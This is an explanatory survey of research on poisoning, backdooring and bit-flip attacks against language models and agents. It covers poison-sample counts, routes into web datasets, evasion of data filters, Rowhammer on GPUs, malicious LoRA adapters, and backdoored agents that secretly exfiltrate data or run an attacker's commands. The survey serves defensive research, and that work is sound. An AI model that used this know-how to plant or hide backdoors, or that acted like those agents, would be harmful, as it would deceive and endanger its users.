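The theorems don't establish how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Researchers used to give the amount as a percentage of the training text, typically 0.1%. If that were right, large models would be fairly safe, because an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew.

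### The same 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They generally used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

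Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern produces gibberish when the trigger appears in its prompt and writes normally otherwise. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a service useless on chosen inputs. It appealed to the researchers mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

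Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. It is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training for every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

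The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make up 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest training set, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

This share is one token in about 620,000, roughly 1/6,000 of the 0.99% in Kearns and Li's theorem, which concerns average error rather than backdoors. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's standard training set, a share more than twenty times as large, and had much the same effect.

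Clean examples dilute the poisoned ones in the two-weight classifier because its learning algorithm takes a plain average. The language models were trained by gradient descent, which does not take a plain average, and this is probably one reason they behaved differently. Each poisoned document moves the weights towards linking the trigger with gibberish, and the clean documents hardly move them back because they never contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some of the remaining dilution.

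To check that gibberish wasn't a special case, Souly and colleagues planted a different behaviour in Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers also released its half-trained versions. Three Latin words triggered a switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

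Within the range tested, collecting more untampered text gave no protection. But nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a training set of 11 trillion tokens, where they would make up one token in 26 million.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and companies often pay outside contractors to write the examples, so an attacker might be able to poison the data by working as a contractor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's public model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, they added one that paired a refusal with a harmful request lacking the trigger, so that the model would still look safe in ordinary tests. The remaining examples were harmless.

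They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still decided the outcome. They summarised the results with a fitted equation:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. As k grows, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 86%. Suppose n goes from 1,000 to 100,000. Its logarithm grows by a factor of 5/3, so 0.86^k has to shrink by the same factor to keep the success rate where it was. That takes between three and four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations would fit about as well, so this one is only a summary of the range they tested.

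Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. On the 1,000-example set, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

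The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples for Llama came at the start, enough training on harmless data afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. A developer could therefore train on their most trusted data last, with almost no extra effort. Later experiments showed that how well this works depends on the backdoor.

### Clean data that makes a weak poison stronger

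Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data created a backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen3-8B, a public model with 8 billion weights. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from such lists if both started from the same weights, but a fresh copy fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the unmodified model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German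 to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German. When the researchers fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned, the rate of German peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned.

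Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't tell what the German goes with. The name Michael and the number task always appear together, and training tends to attach the habit to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The habit then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean lists without the name show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the habit that the trigger brings out is

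L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays near 0.06 however much clean data there is, which fits the finding that the real model needed about 500. Since the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% does not test it.

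The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which involved no second model. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. When the researchers put the patch on digits that had never been poisoned, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it called 60.5% of them a 7. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the clean data have to resemble the poison for the effect to occur.

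Another test was closer to a safety problem. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming a task's grading, and each included an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions deliberately, hoping that the model will behave badly only when it receives them. Under that instruction, a model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The rate was 15.7% when four fifths of the training data were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks. Without the instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

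This makes screening harder, because a company might fine-tune a model on a supplier's examples alone, find nothing wrong, and then mix them with the clean data that activate the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing whatever distinguishes each supplier's data, such as names, templates and tags, before mixing, but they have not tested this. In the German experiment, removing the names eliminated the effect. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments cover only the fine-tuning of two small models, with 8 billion and about 4 billion weights, and the effect depends on details such as the training algorithm. It is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining.

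### Harder behaviours, and the training that comes afterwards

Producing gibberish and switching to German are easy behaviours to teach a model. Developers also fine-tune a pretrained model extensively before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a small-scale test, they trained the poisoned Pythia model on questions in German with answers in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, which a real developer may not know.

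In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour and a fuller training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out users' requests by typing commands on a computer. This later training had three stages: imitating good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and practising tasks that a program could check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a single fixed command gives them lasting control over what the agent runs.

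One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once.

| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
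|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training barely affected the strongest backdoor, which succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first of the three stages and 92.7% after the last. Standard tests showed no loss of ability. The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a software update note saying that a certain path calls for the command. Imitation conversations, which a filter could recognise by their format, succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the file path and never with the rare string.

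At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, Hu and colleagues used about half a million poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues. When they cut this to 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens in all, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. That is slightly more poisoned text than the 420,000 tokens with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. The result comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues didn't try the stronger file-path trigger at this level. Still, it suggests that 250 documents are enough for a simple behaviour, but that an attacker who wants a useful one may need far more.

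Ordinary fine-tuning was much more effective against a different kind of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, 7.4 points remained. Fine-tuning thus removed the poison's effect more completely in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size. A possible reason is that this poison had no trigger. It changed how the models answered ordinary questions, which fine-tuning adjusts, while a model can't unlearn its response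 to a trigger that is missing from the fine-tuning data.

Later training on clean data is therefore a defence that adds little work, since developers do it anyway, but they can't rely on it. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, or to confine the agent to a sealed-off environment. Such checks work whatever the trigger is. They move the security burden from whoever assembled the data to whoever operates the agent, and they would not detect a model that had only learned to recommend one aircraft maker.

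### Getting poison into the training set

All these researchers poisoned the data themselves. An outsider has to get the poison in by some other route, and in 2023 that was cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption. Anyone training on one had to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domains had expired, and whoever bought one could serve any image they liked, though they could not change the captions. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets.

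The other route was Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles for others to reuse. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after an editor had removed it from the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

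Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks. The maintainer publishes a hash of each picture, and the downloading program rejects any file that doesn't match. The researchers also supplied the code for this to the most popular downloading program. The check takes little computation, but it also rejects pictures that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed, so users lose some good data. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted editors have had time to revert bad ones.

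A hash can't help if the poison was already on the page when the curator collected it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often that could happen through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many training sets. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software that prepares training data. The text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives

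0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Only about 6,400 of these would accept comments, which is well within the reach of a program that posts automatically. For the half a million documents in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack, the same arithmetic gives more than 370 million pages.

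The estimate for 250 documents may be too favourable to the attacker. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues planted. Graf and colleagues also didn't post the comments on live websites, where spam protection might have blocked some of them. Developers increasingly use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims about companies and products. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because their text doesn't appear in the archived version of the page.

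### How much poison the filters catch

The filters that prepare web text for training were built to remove spam and badly written pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how these filters handle deliberate errors. Its main test material came from Poison Fountain, a service that an opponent of AI runs to feed text and code with planted mistakes to programs that collect training data. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found at least one error in 66.5% of the code files. A standard filter for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's files and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code.

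For text, the results depended on which of three public filtering systems the researchers used:

| Material | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already accepted into FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM removes most of the poison, but it is a weaker defence than this suggests because it also discards almost everything else. FineWeb's system kept more of the poison than of the genuine documentation that the poison resembles. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the removals to a rule about how many words contain letters, which has nothing to do with whether the text is true. Removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs in a set of machine-generated nonsense pages also cut their survival in FineWeb's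 system from 91.9% to 16.4%, so an attacker could get most such pages through by punctuating them properly. The researchers also tested poison from three published attacks that are known to work. The filters kept it at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for its clean counterparts.

Filters designed to find poisoned data can do better, at least for captioned images. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one that caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 test datasets, while three older methods caught between 7.4% and 46.9%. It also removed 5.4% of the clean examples. If these rates held for LAION-400M and 0.01% of it were poisoned, the filter would miss about 640 of the 40,000 poisoned images and remove about 21.6 million clean ones. A developer with plenty of data may accept losing a twentieth of it, but nobody could inspect all the rejected images to learn whether an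 attack had taken place.

Results for fine-tuning text are weaker. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three programs that look for unusual text. In most configurations, the programs found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses language models to predict how a dataset will affect a model, then deletes the examples responsible. This method found harmful examples in a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, but its benefit was mixed compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

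Removing the suspicious examples may not remove the behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted habits that one of Google's Gemini models had picked up in fine-tuning without any attacker. For two of these habits, they found small sets of prompts that they could delete from the data without removing the habit, although it disappeared when a different model wrote the answers to the same prompts. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed in a deliberate stress test that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

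Knowing where the data came from avoids some of these problems because nobody has to recognise poison by reading it. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from web pages before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to see what visitors have added. They have not measured how well these methods work. Stripping comments would also remove legitimate ones, and it wouldn't help if the attacker owned the page.

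### From the laboratory to a real training run

No experiment has yet followed an attack from planting the poison to training a model on it. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues began with the poison already in the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of getting it there, but trained their models on separately prepared poison. Zhang and colleagues found output from real anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, and one such page in the released FineWeb dataset, but did not train any models on it. Multiplying the results gives only a rough idea of the overall risk, because each experiment used a different kind of poison and the companies with the most capable models keep their filters secret.

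Another gap is that the largest model in these pretraining experiments had only 13 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues, who tested the most dangerous behaviour, stopped at 4 billion. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success rose with model size throughout their tests, but they could not afford to check. If the number of documents needed really is nearly constant, attackers could also rehearse on a model small enough to train cheaply and expect a similar number to work on a much larger one.

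Laboratory experiments also can't show how often people tamper with training data in practice. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, but that is only weak evidence of safety because a working backdoor can easily go unnoticed. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger and can test for it directly, while the developer of a commercial model would have to guess the trigger.

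## Experiments that alter a finished model

A developer could train on clean data and still run a harmful model if somebody changes the weights after training. In the classifier with two weights, overwriting one number did as much damage as poisoning the training data. Real models have millions or billions of weights, so it matters how many an attacker has to change. Some researchers have studied memory faults in computers already running a model. Others have altered models as an attacker would before publishing them for download.

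### What one binary digit can do

Many models store each weight as 16 binary digits, in a format that works like scientific notation. One digit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction. If the exponent digits spell the number E and the fraction digits spell f, the weight is normally

± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14, which is 01110 in binary, and f = 0. Flipping the first exponent digit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by 65,536. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, compare it with two other flips of the same weight:

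| Digit flipped | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last fraction digit | 0.500488 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First exponent digit | 32,768 |

A weight this large can outweigh all the others combined. In the linear model that scores an image of 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, flipping the first exponent bit of one positive weight raises it to about 655. The other 9,999 weights together can change the score by less than 100, so the altered pixel determines the answer whenever its brightness is above about 0.15.

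A flip in the other direction shrinks a weight. In this format, a weight of 2 has the exponent digits 10000 and fraction digits that are all zeros. Flipping the first exponent digit leaves only zeros, which stand for the number 0. One bit flip therefore turns the sound classifier with weights (2, −1) into the tampered one with weights (0, −1).

The damage from flipping one bit of a weight depends on the number format. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, uses eight bits for the exponent, and flipping the highest of them turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Developers also compress models by rounding the weights to 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). One flip can then move a weight by at most 128 of the 256 available steps, which limits the harm.

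### Flips on a real graphics card

Computer memory stores each binary digit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge slowly leaks away, so the memory refreshes it many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and if a program accesses one row very often, the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. A cell that loses enough charge before the next refresh changes its value. Rowhammer attacks exploit this. The program never writes to the cell that changes, so the usual rules about which program may write where do not stop the attack.

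Researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer many times on computers' main memory. Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory, with slower access and more frequent refreshes. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) gave the first demonstration on a separate graphics card, the 48 GB NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four of its memory banks, the blocks into which a memory chip is divided, and produced eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank.

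They tested these flips on five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. A single flip in the first exponent bit of a weight lowered accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on the model. AlexNet, the oldest of the five, normally classifies only about 56% of the standard test photographs correctly, so a drop of this size would leave it almost no correct answers.

The attacker has to run a program on the same card as the victim, with ordinary user rights, and the victim's data must share a memory bank with the attacker's. Lin and colleagues point out that this can happen when a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one card. The attacker looks for weak cells in their own share of the memory, and then has to get the victim's weights placed on those cells.

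The attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, so the number format matters here too. Suppose a weak cell holds the first exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. If the victim stores weights in 32 bits instead, each weight fills two of the old 16-bit slots. The weak cell then holds either the first exponent bit or a minor bit of the fraction, depending on which half of the weight is stored there. Flipping that fraction bit changes the weight by at most 0.2%, which would hardly affect the network. An attack that wrecks a 16-bit model can therefore fail against a 32-bit version on the same card.

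Lin and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed it. The cards used for the largest language models, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, may not be equally vulnerable. They use a different kind of memory, and the researchers saw no bit flips when they tried the attack on an A100.

### One flip in a language model

Language models have far more weights than image classifiers, but earlier findings were mixed on whether this makes them sturdier. Guo and colleagues cite one study in which flipping only the signs of weights did no obvious damage to language models, and another in which 3 to 10 flips were enough to cripple models with 8-bit weights.

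Guo and colleagues looked for a single flip that would ruin a model while leaving the altered weight looking normal. They allowed a flip only if the new value stayed between the smallest and largest weights in the same layer. This excludes the jump from 0.5 to 32,768, which a simple check would catch and which can crash the program. They then ranked the weights by the formula

impact = |gradient| × largest permitted change.

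A weight's gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as the weight changes. The search calculates a weight's impact by multiplying its gradient by the largest permitted change. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, for example, the largest permitted change to a weight of 0.5 comes from flipping its sign, which moves it by 1. With a gradient of 0.2, its impact is 1 × 0.2, or 0.2. The search keeps the 100 highest-scoring candidates and tests them on real questions. It saves time by skipping the rest of a layer once no remaining weight could make the list. For a model with 14.8 billion weights, it scored only 15,569, and a typical search took tens of minutes.

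The researchers tested seven models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. One of the tests was MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | BF16: score before and after one flip | INT8: score before and after | Flips used in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53%, 0% | 48%, 0% | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 68%, 0% | 69%, 0% | 1 |
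| Gemma3-12B | 72%, 0% | 64%, 4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77%, 0% | 79%, 8% | 1 |

A single bit flip was enough in every BF16 test. When the attack could touch only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took between three and seven. But most real 8-bit models keep some weights in a 16-bit format, and when Guo and colleagues allowed flips in those as well, one flip was always enough. Each figure is the best of three attempts, so an attacker with one attempt might do worse.

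The researchers made these flips in software, on models they had loaded themselves. Doing the same through Rowhammer would be much harder. The search found 40 bits in the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B that could each push its exam score below the level of guessing. The model has about 237 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in six billion tries. There may be other damaging bits that the search did not try or that its range rule excluded. But an attacker on a real card has only a few weak cells to work with, and would have to get exactly the right part of the model stored on one of them. To run the search, the attacker would also need a copy of the weights, which anyone can get for a public model but not for a company's private one.

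A score of 0% is also easy to notice. Guessing would get a quarter of the questions right, so a model that gets none has stopped giving usable answers. The attack is stealthy only in that the altered weight has an ordinary value. An operator who regularly asked the model a few questions with known answers would soon notice the failure and could reload the intact file from disk.

### Checking weights while the model runs

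Hashing the model file cannot detect a flip in memory, because the file has not changed. The most direct defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check digits alongside the data. The common design can repair one flipped digit in each small block and detect two. Lin and colleagues found at most one flip in each row of memory, so this kind of error correction should have repaired all eight. They assumed that it was switched off and left attacks on error-correcting memory for later work.

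Cards like the A6000 let users turn error correction on or off. Error correction takes up part of the memory and can slow the card down. Amazon and Google let cloud customers disable it. A customer who turns it off saves money and takes on the risk, which seems fair when no one else relies on the model. But a customer who sells a service built on the model passes that risk on to users who don't know how the card is set up.

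An operator can also check the weights in software by adding them up in a fixed way, recording the result, and repeating the sum from time to time. Even a simple checksum like this always detects a single flipped bit. A model with 14.8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 29.6 GB, and an A6000 can read roughly 770 GB of memory per second, so reading every weight takes about 0.04 seconds. The model already reads all its weights to produce one token for one user, so checking after every 1,000 tokens would add about 0.1% to the reading, plus the time needed to compute the sum. Answers given between a flip and the next check would still be wrong.

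Checking for unusually large weights would take even less computation and would catch the flip from 0.5 to 32,768. But it would miss every flip Guo and colleagues used, because they chose flips that would pass this check.

### Models altered before anyone downloads them

Someone who publishes a model can alter it without disturbing the memory of anyone's computer. Many companies release open-weight models, which anyone may download, change and publish again. The usual way to change one with little computation is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original ones. The most common type, LoRA, leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the adapter for that table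 has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear gave an open-weight model further training and planted a vulnerability in about an hour for under $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the software security company Semgrep. According to Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), she first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept even when she told it directly to go back to the old one. She then used just ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The model went on doing this for new requests and in subject areas that the examples had not covered.

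According to Paxton-Fear, larger models were easier to alter than small ones. Hu and colleagues found the same tendency when they poisoned pretraining data. Antipov does not name the model or give a success rate, so the experiment is better evidence about the price of an attack than about its reliability.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a more detailed test on five open-weight models with different designs. The researcher trained one adapter for each model on a single GPU, which took between 14 minutes and a few hours. The altered models were meant to misbehave only when a user asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They inserted potentially malicious code every time they received such a request, and behaved normally on all the other tasks the researcher tried. The trigger is a task rather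 than a secret code word, so the attacker never has to send the model anything. A company could test such a model on its own software, find nothing wrong, and correctly conclude that the model was harmless for that purpose.

Backdoored models can also misuse the tools that their users give them. Antipov reports that David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built a model that stole data while it worked on drug development, sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a drug company's researchers add an adapter to a sound, well-tested model so that it understands their field. The malicious adapter takes up 35 MB and took one GPU and 270 examples to train. A full model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, over 400 times as much, so someone who carefully checks the main model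 may not think to check the small adapter added to it.

People have ordinary reasons for downloading altered models. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* discusses "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, has abliterated versions of most popular open-weight models. ProjectDiscovery's researchers backdoored a model with 7 billion weights and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model sent a project's passwords and keys to the attacker. The copy of Codex was genuine, but its security did not help because the commands came from the model the user had chosen to run.

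### Backdoors without any training

All these attackers had to write training examples, but in November 2026 researchers at Microsoft altered a model without any. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, was enough to turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent". *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining, and that the altered agent runs an attacker's command when it meets a chosen trigger. The researchers picked neurons that were mostly dormant, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. This would help to explain why the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.

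Even the skill needed to choose the right weights is becoming less of an obstacle. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on work at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which researchers told two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what a backdoor should do. The AI agents inspected and edited the weights of five open-weight models that read both images and text, some of which websites use to screen out harmful images. For each model, the agents also designed an image trigger that people could not see. Success rates reached 100%, each backdoor cost less than $30, and the smallest edits changed 0.0003% of a model's weights, or about 9,000 weights in a model with 3 billion.

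Flipping one bit can destroy a model's accuracy, but these hidden and precise backdoors required edits to several neurons or thousands of weights. Experiments with poisoned training data showed a similar gap between simple damage and useful backdoors. The gap may not be fundamental, since Lin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both cite earlier work that planted backdoors in image models through bit flips. The number of changes hardly matters for someone who publishes a model, because they can edit their own copy as much as they like.

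### Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. In the article *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways into the same supply chain. Either can hijack a coding agent that a company has built with outside materials and make it run an attacker's code.

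Publishing a poisoned dataset differs from publishing a backdoored checkpoint mainly in who does the training. With a dataset, the attacker depends on the victim's training to produce the backdoor, and the victim chooses the model, the learning rate, the order of the examples and what other data to mix in. Souly and colleagues found that such choices can greatly change how much poison an attacker needs. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint makes these choices and can test different settings until the backdoor works before releasing the model.

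*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a two-stage method for planting backdoors in coding agents with 4 and 9 billion weights. The researchers first trained an adapter on about 15,000 coding tasks. They then used 100 to 200 tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. To measure how well the backdoor was hidden, they compared each altered model with its clean version on two ordinary coding tests. The second stage needed four high-end GPUs, which makes the method more expensive than Paxton-Fear's experiment, but a criminal group could rent that hardware. An attacker who had only slipped a few examples into someone else's dataset could not add a second stage of training or run those tests.

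Paxton-Fear's ten examples are also fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The models and behaviours were different, so these numbers alone don't prove that altering a finished model takes fewer poisoned examples. But it is plausible, because an attacker who controls the training doesn't have to mix the poisoned examples with anyone else's data.

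An attacker who poisons a dataset instead can affect every developer who trains on it, including companies that keep their weights secret and developers who would never download a stranger's model. A poisoned checkpoint affects only people who use it or build on it, and their later training might weaken the backdoor.

Defenders can inspect data more easily than model weights. A suspicious buyer can read a dataset of 270 examples in an afternoon, although cleverly written poison would get past them. Nobody can read 35 MB of adapter weights that way, and the buyer never sees the examples that produced the adapter, because they stay on the attacker's computer. Many poisoned checkpoints begin as data poisoning in this sense, but the buyer cannot find the problem by checking their own training data, which is clean.

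### What a fingerprint can settle

In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Paxton-Fear's employer, Semgrep, concluded that there is no method for working out everything a large model does, even when its weights are public. An expert can do this with an ordinary program by taking it apart. Semgrep says the industry lacks reliable tools for finding tampering, and it calls for independent auditors and for standards on recording where models come from. The company sells security tools and so has an interest in the subject, but it acknowledges, against its own case, that there is no public evidence of anyone having deliberately poisoned a widely used open-weight model.

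*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the older methods already cover this, because retraining a model creates a new file with a new hash. Users who accept only files with the original publisher's hash are therefore safe from altered copies. The post argues that hosted models are the bigger worry, since customers who reach a model over the internet can't hash it, and the company running it can replace the weights without telling them.

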